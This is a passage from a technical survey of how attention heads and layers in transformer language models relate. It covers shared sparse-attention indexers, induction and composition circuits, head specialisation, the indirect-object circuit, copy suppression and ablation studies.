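High coverage was clearly not enough to make the positions interchangeable. But coverage was measured on texts of 8,192 tokens and may be lower at 128,000, where 2,048 positions are only 1.6% of the text. The 26-point gap between the two versions with pairs of layers may reflect the jointly trained indexers learning to choose positions for both layers, the rest of that model learning to work with shared sets, or both. Zan and colleagues credit the indexers' objective, but their comparison can't separate the two effects.

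The average loss would not have revealed these failures. Groups of four layers raised the training loss by less than 0.002 compared with full attention, and Zan and colleagues attribute this small increase to the many short texts in the training data. *IndexCache* could rely on language-modelling loss probably because its calibration texts were 200,000 tokens long. Even sharing between pairs of layers may reduce accuracy slightly. After fine-tuning, pairs averaged 55.8 on a broader set of long-text tests, compared with 56.1 for separate indexers, but they scored 93.1 on the recall tests in that set, compared with 96.3.

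The two studies disagree about groups of four, which lost almost nothing in *IndexCache*. Zan and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and text length may be responsible. The tests also differ, since *IndexCache* reports averages over several benchmarks, while LongCat's groups of four failed at retrieval at the longest lengths.

After joint training, layers that share a set of positions have 100% overlap by design, so the overlap no longer measures how similar their separate selections would be. The indexer has learned to include positions the other layers need, and those layers have learned to work with the positions it selects. In the main phase of *IndexCache*'s training, the indexer's loss also covers only positions already in the set, so it gives no direct signal to add one that a reuse layer is missing. Good performance shows that the model can learn to work with shared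 positions. To find out which positions a reuse layer would select on its own, a researcher would have to restore full attention in that layer and check which positions receive the most weight.

### Shared sets in deployed models

Z.ai built index sharing, which it calls IndexShare, into GLM-5.2. According to *LongStraw* (2026), the released configuration has 78 layers, of which 21 compute a set of up to 2,048 positions and 57 reuse one. After the first two layers, the rest form groups of four, with one layer that computes a set and three that reuse it. Z.ai states in *GLM 5*, its page on the model family, that sharing cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context length of 1 million tokens. Tan and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 keeps this design, and Raschka lists Tencent's Hy4 as another model that uses it.

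These models show that sharing is compatible with strong performance at scale. They are weak evidence about what layers need, because there is no published GLM-5.2 with an indexer in every layer to compare with. The best evidence on a related model comes from *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), which removed increasing numbers of indexers from GLM-5 and reported the change in score, with and without distillation (training that teaches an indexer to imitate attention weights):

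| Indexers kept | LongBench | RULER | LongBench, distilled | RULER, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −1.2 | +2.9 | −0.2 | +2.0 |
| 1/4 | −0.2 | +0.7 | −0.8 | +0.9 |
| 1/8 | 0.0 | +1.6 | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| 1/16 | −11.5 | −61.3 | −0.1 | −7.4 |
| 1/32 | −17.3 | −47.5 | −0.8 | −14.4 |

Performance holds up until only an eighth of the indexers remain, then drops sharply. The loss on RULER is larger with 1/16 of the indexers than with 1/32, and the intervals do not overlap, which again suggests that it matters which indexers remain. Distillation recovers most of the lost performance. Retrieval is still worse when one set of positions serves very many layers, but this barely affects LongBench scores.

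*You Only Index Once* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes much further with a design called cross-layer sparse attention (CLSA). Its 4-billion-parameter model has 32 layers. The first 16 attend only to the last 512 tokens and produce a single store of keys and values. The other 16 read from this store, and one indexer selects 2,048 positions for all of them. These layers differ only in their queries and in how they process what they read. The indexer learns from the attention pattern averaged over all heads in these 16 layers.

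The shared set covered 76% to 84% of the attention in three kinds of text, yet the loss changed by at most 0.0054. Retrieval failures might not show up in the loss, as happened in LongCat. But the model also had the best average on RULER at 32,000 tokens, ahead of an ordinary transformer and a full-attention version of the same design, so it does not seem to have lost its ability to retrieve.

Mass coverage therefore does not reliably predict whether a layer can use another layer's positions. About 80% was enough for layers trained to share, while 93% was not enough for layers that had learned to use their own sets. CLSA is also a special case, because its layers share keys and values as well as positions. In *Autonomy-of-Heads*, performance collapsed when layers borrowed keys and values that they had not learned to use. CLSA's success shows that layers can be trained to share, but it is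 little evidence of whether the layers of an ordinary model agree.

### How borrowed sets drift

*Prism Attention* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how a set of positions borrowed from another layer becomes outdated. The researchers compared the top 128 positions in layers one to seven apart while Qwen3-4B solved mathematics and science problems. Overlap fell as the layers got further apart, and it fell faster after 8,000 tokens than after 1,000. Some of the difference between the two lengths comes from chance, since random sets of 128 would overlap by about 12.5% after 1,000 tokens and 1.6% after 8,000.

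They then looked up where each later layer's top 128 positions ranked in the earlier layer. Most were in the earlier layer's top 128 or just below it, between ranks 129 and 512. In an 8,000-token context, 512 randomly chosen positions would include only about 6% of the later layer's top 128. The pattern also appeared in a Llama-based model, in GLM-4.7-Flash, and in tasks such as summarisation, although the amount of drift varied between tasks.

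If the missing positions are close to the cut-off, a reuse layer should do well when it can choose from a slightly larger pool. In Prism Attention, the anchor layer passes on four times as many positions as each layer will use, and every later layer selects its own top-k set from them with its own queries and keys. The researchers tested this on AIME problems from 2025, with sets of 1,024 positions:

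| How layers get their positions | One anchor in 4 layers | One anchor in 9 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reuse | 50.1% | 43.3% |
| Direct reuse, anchors chosen by loss | 59.2% | 52.8% |
| New selection from a wider pool | 62.6% | 59.0% |
| New selection, anchors chosen by loss | 64.4% | 60.9% |

The same model scored 63.3% when every layer selected from the whole text. Selecting again from the wider pool therefore recovered almost all of the lost accuracy with one layer in four as an anchor, even without a search for the best anchors. These figures are based on 64 attempts at each problem, so they are less noisy than many AIME scores. They support the view that the same broad pool of positions is useful to nearby layers, but the most important positions within it differ from layer to layer.

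Some of the apparent drift may come from head numbering. Tian and colleagues computed overlap separately for each head and don't mention matching heads between layers, so they probably compared same-numbered heads. Their method also gives each key head its own scores, and they don't describe how key heads in different layers correspond. Direct reuse may have done badly partly because heads received positions from the wrong heads, and the wider pool may have made up for this. Repeating the test with matched heads would separate the effect of mismatched heads from actual drift.

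A result from Zan and colleagues does not fit easily with this account. For groups of four layers, doubling the shared set from 2,048 to 4,096 positions did not recover the loss on long texts. If the missing positions had been just below the cut-off, the larger set should have included many of them. However, their texts were much longer, and they trained their indexer on the average of four layers, so a position that matters to only one layer could rank far below the cut-off.

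*LatentIndex* (2026) further supports the idea that layers need different selections. In DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, layers that shared the indexer's keys but chose their own positions captured more of the attention than layers that reused a finished set, especially in long texts. Tan and colleagues describe a similar compromise in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where some layers reuse a set unchanged and others select again from a pool that an earlier layer assembled.

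### Interchangeable positions and different functions

When a swap succeeds, the borrowed set contains enough of what the reuse layer needs, but the layer may still do a different job with the same positions. Suppose both layers attend to a name and a verb. The first might give 90% of its weight to the name and copy its spelling, while the second gives 90% to the verb and copies its tense. They could exchange top-k sets without loss, but removing either layer would remove information that the other does not supply. To show that two layers have the same function, a researcher would have to replace one layer's output with the other's, which none of these experiments does.

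A failed swap is also ambiguous, because a few positions can cause it. Tian and colleagues reduced the number of anchor layers in GLM-5.2 from 21 to 10. At 128,000 tokens, the RULER average fell only from 95.5 to 93.1. Most of the 13 tasks barely changed, but two that require finding one planted fact among several fell from 100 to 86 and 88. When 11 of the reuse layers could select again from a wider pool, those two scores rose to 98 and 100.

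A mismatch over a few tokens would explain this pattern better than a general difference between the layers' functions, because a general difference should affect more tasks. But Tian and colleagues did not record which positions were missing when the model answered incorrectly. One could test this directly by adding the missing positions back one at a time and seeing which restore the correct answer.

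## Small models in which the heads' roles are known

For most large models, we have no independent account of each head's role to check an overlap score against. Researchers have worked out some small models in much more detail, so we can compare what their heads do with what a heatmap would show.

### The induction circuit

The best-understood case is the induction circuit, a pair of heads in successive layers that continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues discovered it in 2021 in attention-only models with two layers, and it does not appear in those with one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains that the first head copies information from each token into the next. The second, the induction head, searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that came after it.

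Take the five-token text "the cat sat . the", where the model should predict "cat" next:

1. In layer 0, a previous-token head attends one position back from every query position. From position 2 ("cat"), it attends to position 1 and adds to the residual stream at position 2 the information that the preceding token was "the".
2. In layer 1, the induction head computes its keys from the updated stream, so the key at position 2 now reflects both "cat" and the "the" before it.
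3. At position 5, the induction head's query comes from the current token, "the". It matches the key at position 2, which therefore gets most of the weight.
4. The induction head copies "cat" from position 2, which raises the probability of "cat" as the next token.

One layer is not enough, because position 2 at first contains only "cat" and position 5 contains only "the", so a query from position 5 has nothing to match at position 2. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) makes this point for a two-layer model with one head per layer.

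Suppose we now measure the top-1 overlap of these two heads. When an induction head finds no earlier match, it attends to the first token and does nothing, so the first token is its attention sink:

| Query position | Previous-token head attends to | Induction head attends to | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 (cat) | 1 | 1 (sink) | 100% |
| 3 (sat) | 2 | 1 (sink) | 0% |
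| 4 (.) | 3 | 1 (sink) | 0% |
| 5 (the) | 4 | 2 | 0% |

The average overlap is 40%, and all of it comes from positions where the induction head is idle. At position 5, where the circuit makes its prediction, the overlap is zero. A larger k would not necessarily help. The previous-token head that Elhage and colleagues studied also gave some weight to the current token and the token two back, so its top-3 set at position 5 would be {3, 4, 5}, which still leaves out position 2.

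The overlap is zero even though the induction head depends completely on the previous-token head. It can find "cat" only because the previous-token head moved information from position 1 to position 2. Overlap compares where two heads attend from the same query position, but a later head often depends on what an earlier head wrote at a different position. To find the link, a researcher has to check where the earlier head attended (position 1) from the position the later head attends to (position 2).

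The two heads can also attend to the same position while doing different work. In "on and on", the previous-token head attends from the second "on" to "and". The induction head also attends to "and", because "and" followed the first "on", so their top-1 overlap is 100%. But the previous-token head records which token came before, while the induction head predicts that "and" will come next.

Elhage and colleagues also tested this mechanism on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where the model could not rely on which words usually follow each other. The induction heads still attended to the right positions. Induction heads matter in larger models too. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing them reduced two models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to chance on a synthetic task.

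### Three kinds of composition

When a later head uses what an earlier head wrote, Elhage and colleagues call this composition. There are three kinds, because a head reads the residual stream in three ways:

- **Query composition:** the earlier head writes at the query position and changes what the later head searches for.
- **Key composition:** the earlier head writes at another position and changes how well that position matches the later head's query.
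- **Value composition:** the earlier head writes at the position the later head attends to and changes what the later head copies from there.

The induction circuit uses key composition. In query composition, by contrast, the two heads work from the same query position, but they can still attend to different places. For example, an earlier head might copy a name from one sentence so that a later head can find that name in another.

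Value composition can produce the opposite error, where heads overlap heavily but are not redundant. Suppose two adjacent layers each have a previous-token head. In "the cat sat", the first head copies information about "the" to position 2, and the second copies it from position 2 to position 3. Together they move information two positions, which neither can do alone. Yet both attend to the previous token at every query position, so their top-1 overlap is 100%.

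Elhage and colleagues suggest that such pairs may explain why they often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back. This remains a conjecture, since value composition had only a small effect on the loss in the two-layer model they analysed.

The composition score measures from the weights alone how strongly a later head reads what an earlier head writes. Let $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ be the query-key part of a head and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ its value-output part. For an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, the score for key composition is

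$$C_K = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For query composition, the transpose of $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ replaces $W_{QK}^{(2)}$, and for value composition, $W_{OV}^{(2)}$ replaces it. The score is 0 if the later head reads from none of the residual stream directions that the earlier head writes to.

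For example, a residual stream might have only two numbers, with the earlier head copying the first and writing nothing to the second. A later head has a score of 1 if its keys depend only on the first number and 0 if they depend only on the second. If its query-key part weights both numbers equally, the score is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

Like overlap, the composition score has a chance level. Two heads with random weights would score about $1/\sqrt{D}$ in a residual stream of $D$ numbers, which is 0.06 for $D = 256$, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the score of random matrices. They later found an error in the code behind their diagram of the scores. The corrected diagram still showed strong key composition between the previous-token head and the induction heads, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

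Composition scores don't depend on head numbers or on a head's internal coordinates, but they only show that a later head *could* use what an earlier head writes. The earlier head may write very little on a given text, or the later head may attend to positions where it wrote nothing useful. The scores also miss influence that passes through a feed-forward network between them. To confirm that one head depends on another, a researcher has to change the earlier head's output and check whether the later head's behaviour changes.

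### Heads that change together during training

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed the heads of a small model throughout training. The model has two attention layers of eight heads each, no feed-forward networks and about 3 million parameters. The researchers trained it for around 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of varied text. They identified some heads from their attention patterns. For each head, they also replaced its output with its average and examined the 1,000 predictions that got worse by the most. This gave four types (layers and heads are both numbered from 0):

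| Type | What the head does | Heads in layer 0 | Heads in layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Attends to the token before | 1, 4 | None |
| Current-token | Attends almost entirely to its own position | 5 | None |
| Induction | Continues repeated sequences | None | 6, 7 |
| Multigram | Helps predict common sequences, such as "prevent ... from" | 0, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0 to 5 |

To track each head, Wang and colleagues estimated its local learning coefficient, a measure of how much information its weights hold. They made many small random changes to one head's weights, kept all other weights fixed, and measured how much the loss rose on average:

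$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)] - \ell(w^*)\right)$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the head's current weights, $w$ for the changed weights and $\ell$ for the loss. The factor $n\beta$ was 30, so the coefficient is 30 times the average rise in loss. A low value means many changes to the head hardly affect the model's predictions, which suggests the head does something simple.

The heads' curves were similar at first, then diverged by type. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape and size without using the labels, the groups matched the head types. The match was clearest in layer 1, where four different clustering methods separated the two induction heads from the rest. It was less clear in layer 0, where one multigram head at first fell into the same group as the previous-token and current-token heads. Layer 1 multigram heads that had memorised more sequences had higher coefficients.

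The researchers also measured the coefficient on particular kinds of data. The two induction heads ended training with almost the same value on ordinary text, but head 6 had a higher value on code. Removing head 6 did the most harm on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters. Both heads follow the same rule for where to attend, so their top-k attention would probably overlap a lot whenever both find a match. However, each head matters more for different kinds of text.

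#### From separate jobs to a shared one

Early in training, multigram heads in both layers seem to memorise simple sequences independently. To see how this changed, Wang and colleagues measured how much each head contributed to matching the predictions of a one-layer model, which can learn only simple sequences. Around the time the previous-token heads formed, this contribution began to fall for the multigram heads in layer 0 while it rose for heads in layer 1.

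Some jobs moved between layers during training. After 8,500 steps, head 0 of layer 0 helped predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end, head 0 of layer 1 did this instead, and head 0 of layer 0 helped predict "ago" only as the end of a word, as in "Santiago".

Composition scores suggest that the multigram heads in layer 0 had started to support those in layer 1. The key-composition scores between the two groups fell early in training, then rose again while the induction heads were forming. For each multigram head in layer 0, the scores with all six multigram heads in layer 1 rose nearly together. The layer 1 heads may all have learned to read the same part of the residual stream, so the rise need not reflect six separate pairings.

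An experiment with brackets provides stronger evidence. Head 5 of layer 1 specialises in closing brackets and quotation marks, and replacing its output with its average sharply increased the loss on made-up sentences with parentheses. The researchers then replaced the outputs of the multigram heads in layer 0 with their averages, but only as inputs to the bracket head. On nested brackets, the loss rose at the point in training when they expected the layer 0 heads to change roles. On brackets without nesting, the replacement raised the loss somewhat while the induction heads were forming but had little effect by the end of training. The bracket head therefore depends on layer 0 mainly when it tracks nesting.

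Wang and colleagues report that removing head 7 of layer 0 harms many of the same predictions as removing the bracket head. However, the bracket head attends mainly to the matching opening bracket, while head 7 spreads its attention more widely. Wang and colleagues did not measure top-k overlap, but with a small k it could easily be low even though both heads contribute to the same task.

Head numbers don't predict roles here either, since only three of the eight same-numbered pairs have the same type, and random pairing would give 3.75 on average. Wang and colleagues also trained the model three more times. Of the four runs in total, two had only one previous-token head and one induction head instead of two of each.

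These additional runs produced similar learning-coefficient curves, so the main pattern does not depend on one random start. The estimates are less certain, because the method assumes that the model has reached a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, and because nobody knows the true coefficients of a transformer. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the heads more than the exact values. The bracket experiment does not depend on these estimates, but it tests only one layer 1 head on one kind of sequence.

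### How heads in one layer come to differ

The experiments with two-layer models show that heads take on different roles, but they don't explain why heads that start out alike diverge. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, studied a model simple enough for them to answer this question mathematically.

In their task, each text is a sequence of $L$ tokens, and each token is a list of $D$ random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal, and the model has to output that token. The signal mixes a few fixed directions $u_1, \dots, u_F$ in proportions that vary between texts. In one version with two directions, the first always has the same sign, and the second is positive in half the texts and negative in the rest.

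Each of the $H$ heads has one learned vector $k_h$, which gives every token $X_\ell$ a score. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the model averages the results over heads:

$$a_{h,\ell} = \frac{e^{k_h \cdot X_\ell}}{\sum_j e^{k_h \cdot X_j}}, \qquad \hat y = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_{h,\ell}\, X_\ell$$

The alignment of head $h$ with direction $f$ is $m_{h,f} = k_h \cdot u_f$. Two heads count as specialised when the distance between their lists of alignments exceeds a small threshold. Sagitova and colleagues also report the cosine similarity between two heads' vectors; a high value means the heads are alike.

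For example, suppose two heads both have an alignment of 1.5 with the constant direction, but alignments of 1 and −1 with the direction that changes sign. If their vectors have no other components, the distance between them is 2 and their cosine similarity is 0.38. Before they diverged, both had an alignment of 0 with the sign-changing direction, so the distance was 0 and the similarity was 1. In the experiments, similarity increased with the strength of the constant direction and decreased with the strength of the sign-changing direction.

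#### When the heads diverge

Training has two phases. In the first, all heads quickly align with the average signal, which is the constant direction in this version. In the second, they stay almost identical for a while, then diverge along the other direction. In a simulation with $D$ = 10,000, the first phase took about 1 unit of training time, and the heads began to diverge after about 10.

The delay arises because identical heads would receive identical updates and never separate. Real heads start with tiny random differences of about $\eta/\sqrt{D}$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the starting weights. These differences grow exponentially at some rate $c$, so the time they take to reach a noticeable size $\delta$ is roughly

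$$\tau \approx \frac{1}{c}\log\frac{\delta\sqrt{D}}{\eta}$$

The role each head takes depends on its random starting weights. If the signal has several directions of different strengths, the heads learn the strongest first.

With two directions and four heads, ordinary softmax attention in this model learns the four combinations of signs (+ +, + −, − + and − −), so the heads specialise but each still responds to both directions. Similarly, when Sagitova and colleagues used images of handwritten digits as the signal, each softmax head learned a mixture of digits. With a different way of normalising attention, which they call Bayes-softmax, the heads learned clearly distinct digits.

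#### What extra heads do

A softmax head that is not aligned with the signal attends to irrelevant tokens and adds noise to the average. Bayes-softmax reduces this noise by normalising over all heads together, which gives more weight to heads with high scores on a text. Another variant adds a constant to the softmax denominator, so a head can give almost no weight to any token. Both outperformed ordinary softmax when the heads could not all align with the signal at once.

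Many heads were also redundant. With eight heads and four directions, the researchers could remove about four heads without much loss, leaving roughly one per direction. Removing more did greater damage in the two variants than with ordinary softmax, which suggests that the variants' remaining heads were more specialised. Sagitova and colleagues point out that extra heads, though harmful in some models, become harmless in theoretical models of another task, linear regression from examples in the prompt.

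Overlap would be an unreliable guide to specialisation even in these models. Two heads that differ only in the second direction can both detect the signal through the constant direction, so they would attend to the same token. If there is no constant direction, two heads with opposite vectors would tend to attend to different tokens, but their low overlap would usually mean that one head is useful on a given text while the other adds noise.

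#### What the model leaves out

The model has no output matrices, and its heads copy tokens unchanged. A head's contribution therefore depends only on where it attends, so the model can't show what happens when two heads attend to the same token but write different information.

The theory's most important omission is depth. Its model has a single attention layer and no residual stream, so no head can use another head's output and none of the three kinds of composition can occur. The argument about identical heads also applies only within a layer, because heads in different layers read different inputs. The theory may therefore explain how heads within a layer diverge, but not how adjacent layers divide their work.

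In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) analyse models with several layers, mainly at the start of training. They prove that if the initial weights are small enough, the same leading terms approximate the weights of every layer. These terms reflect simple statistics of the text, such as which tokens tend to follow each other. The layers become more different later. If this early similarity also holds in larger models, adjacent layers could have similar top-k sets early in training, whatever roles they later acquire. Measuring overlap in checkpoints saved during training would show when the sets begin to diverge.

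## What heads write, and what fails when they are removed

Two heads can have the same attention pattern and opposite effects. Suppose that heads A and B, in adjacent layers, each give 0.8 of their weight to the name "Mary" and 0.2 to an attention sink whose value is zero. The value-output part of head A is a matrix $M$, and that of head B is $-M$. If the representation $x$ of "Mary" hardly changes between the two layers, the heads write

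$$o_A = 0.8\,Mx, \qquad o_B = -0.8\,Mx, \qquad o_A + o_B = 0$$

Suppose $Mx$ raises the logit of "Mary", the score from which the model computes that token's probability, by 3. Then head A raises the logit by 2.4 and head B lowers it by 2.4. The heads have a set overlap of 100% and a divergence of 0. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only head B multiplies the odds of "Mary" by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11.

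To tell these heads apart, researchers have to compare what the heads write, or change a head's output and see what happens to the prediction, because they can't distinguish the heads by comparing attention patterns.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a real case much like this one in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They studied unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be the indirect object, "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of examples. Across all examples, the difference averaged 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1.

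To find the heads responsible, the researchers used a method called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced what one head sends directly to the logits with what it sends for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference falls, the head was helping. They then worked backwards to find the heads that influence those heads, and arrived at a circuit of 26. Three of its seven types act at the last word (head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from 0):

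| Type | Heads | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |

The name movers gave the correct name 0.59 of their attention on average. To check what these heads write, the researchers passed the representations of many names through each head's value-output matrix and looked at which tokens the output favoured. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the matrix for the negative name movers, the name was among the top five 98% of the time.

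Layers 9 and 10 therefore contain heads, such as 9.9 and 10.7, that attend to the same name from the same query position but push its probability in opposite directions. In layers 8 and 9, heads that attend to different names can still be connected. At the last word, head 8.10 attends mainly to "John" and head 9.6 to "Mary", so their top-1 sets would rarely overlap. But 9.6 relies on 8.10 and the other three S-inhibition heads to pick the right name. When the researchers patched all four, the name movers gave more attention to the first "John". On an overlap heatmap for this task, 9.9 and 10.7 would look as if they do the same job, and 8.10 and 9.6 would look unrelated.

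The S-inhibition heads also pass on the location of the first "John" without attending to it. Heads in earlier layers attend from the second "John" to the first, or to the word after it, and write the first one's position at the second "John", where the S-inhibition heads read it. Altering this position information in the earlier heads' output did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. So a head's top-k set can omit the position its output describes.

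### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that head 10.7 works against the right answer because of a behaviour that is useful elsewhere. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

This mechanism is visible in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten that fall most. When the query position contains a prediction of some token, the best-matching key is that token's own in 95.7% of cases. Deleting everything the head does except attending to predicted tokens and suppressing them preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text. Few labels for heads have such complete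 support, although this one covers a single head in a small, old model.

Removing the head's direct effect turned the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident. So one head corrects the excesses of others, and their opposing outputs don't waste two heads as they did in the toy calculation.

Copy suppression also explains the shared attention to "Mary". Head 10.7 attends to a name because earlier heads have predicted it, so its high overlap with the name movers comes partly from responding to what they write.

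### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the work. In the intact model, four of these resembled name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two mainly copied "John".

McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head contributes to this self-repair by comparing its effect on the logit difference before and after the removal. A head whose effect changes from −2 to −0.5 has repaired 1.5. The two negative name movers supplied 39% of the total repair, because with no name movers predicting "Mary" they had less to suppress. The backup heads respond in the opposite way:

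| Head type | When name movers predict a name | Effect of attending to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression | Attends to it more | Lowers its logit |
| Backup | Attends to it less | Raises its logit |

Both types of head change where they attend once the name movers are removed. An overlap heatmap of the intact model can therefore miss a backup head, because it may attend elsewhere while the head it can replace is working.

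Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads arise from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a model. McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so at least this kind of self-repair doesn't depend on dropout.

### Comparing what heads write

In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of heads in Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model with 28 layers of 16 heads. In most layers, at least one pair of heads had nearly orthogonal outputs, with a cosine similarity close to zero. The combined outputs of whole layers, however, changed only gradually with depth. Two neighbouring layers can therefore have similar combined outputs even though the heads inside them write very different things.

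The result for pairs is weaker than it sounds, because sixteen heads form 120 pairs and one dissimilar pair is little evidence about the other 119. The two heads' outputs may also differ just because the heads attend to different positions. Isolating the value-output part would require comparing outputs only for heads with similar attention patterns.

The researchers' causal evidence is stronger. They took long texts with a planted fact, such as a number, and made a second version of each with a different number. They then ran the model on the original text but replaced one head's output with its output from the altered text. If $m$ is the model's logit difference in favour of the original number, $x$ the original text and $x'$ the altered one, the importance of head $h$ is

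$$\mathrm{IE}_h = \frac{m(x) - m(x;\, o_h \leftarrow o'_h)}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

For example, suppose $m$ is 10 for the original text and −10 for the altered one. If replacing one head's output lowers $m$ from 10 to 9.5, the head's importance is 0.5/20, or 0.025. The researchers kept the outputs of later attention layers fixed so that backup heads could not compensate.

Only 29 of the 448 heads had an importance of 0.01 or more, while 407 scored below 0.005. Tan and colleagues write that ten layers contain heads of both kinds, although their table lists nine (19 to 27). A single overlap score for one of these layers averages over heads that retrieval depends on and heads that it barely uses. Removing the most important heads, about 1% of the total, almost destroyed the model's ability to retrieve the number, while removing as many random heads had little effect.

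They then kept ordinary attention in a quarter of the heads, replaced the rest with Gated DeltaNet, and retrained the model. The results depended heavily on which heads they kept:

| Heads that kept ordinary attention | One planted fact | One fact among several | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important in the whole model | 98.7% | 38.4% | 31.7% |
| Same number in every layer, fixed | 85.6% | 27.4% | 28.7% |
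| Random across the whole model | 59.4% | 16.6% | 26.2% |

The importance scores pick out useful heads but understate how many the model needs. When the researchers kept only 10% of heads, accuracy on one fact among several fell from 38.4% to 18.7%, even though they had classed only 6.5% as critical. They suggest that the scores may be incomplete or that the training method may not work well with so few ordinary heads. Another possibility is that the model can do without many heads individually but not together.

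### Comparing weights

The composition score uses the weights of two heads to measure how strongly the later head reads what the earlier one writes. It depends mostly on the directions in which those weights are largest. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, propose a measure that treats all directions equally.

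A head in GPT-2 small can write to only 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and its queries, keys and values each depend on only 64. The Projection Kernel measures how much two of these subspaces have in common. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions one head writes to, and let $U'$ do the same for the directions from which another head forms its queries. Then

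$$\mathrm{PK} = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two subspaces. The value is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. If they share exactly 10 dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, it is 10. This measure has a chance level too: random subspaces of this size would score about 64²/768, or 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

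A small example shows how the composition score and the Projection Kernel differ. An earlier head writes to direction 1 with strength 10 and to direction 2 with strength 1. One later head reads directions 1 and 3 equally, and another reads directions 2 and 3 equally. Their composition scores with the earlier head are 0.70 and 0.07, but the Projection Kernel is 1 in both cases because each later head shares one direction with the earlier head.

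To compare the measures on GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues used 36 heads with known roles, most of them from the indirect-object circuit. They ranked all pairs of earlier and later heads by each measure and tested whether the labelled heads came out on top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.25:

| Link from the earlier head's output to | Projection Kernel | Composition score |
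|---|---|---|
| The later head's queries | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| The later head's keys | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| The later head's values | 0.289 | 0.215 |

The Projection Kernel did better on all three links, although a third measure, Procrustes similarity, beat both on values with 0.428. One of the strongest links to queries ran from head 8.10, the S-inhibition head, to head 9.6, the name mover, and these two heads attend to different names.

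This test favours measures that recover what researchers already know about one task in one model. Even so, some known links did not appear among the 30 strongest of each kind. The Projection Kernel also ignores how strongly a head writes, so it can give a high score to a connection that carries almost no signal. Like the composition score, it leaves out the feed-forward networks. Yamagiwa and colleagues have not tested it on models with rotary position embeddings, which most recent models use.

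### Induction heads and function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used ablation to compare two types of head that might explain how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

The researchers identified induction heads using only attention, by measuring how much weight each head gives to the right position in repeated random sequences. Function-vector heads write a summary of the task, such as "translate into French". To find them, the researchers gave the model ten examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples, and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer.

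Induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlap. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores, and in the others, 5% to 15% of the top induction heads were also top function-vector heads. But such small groups would overlap little even if they were chosen at random. In a model with 1,024 heads, two random groups of 20 would share only 0.4 heads on average. The percentiles are more informative. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads were at around the same percentiles for the function-vector score. The types are distinct, but a head that scores high on one measure usually scores fairly high on the other.

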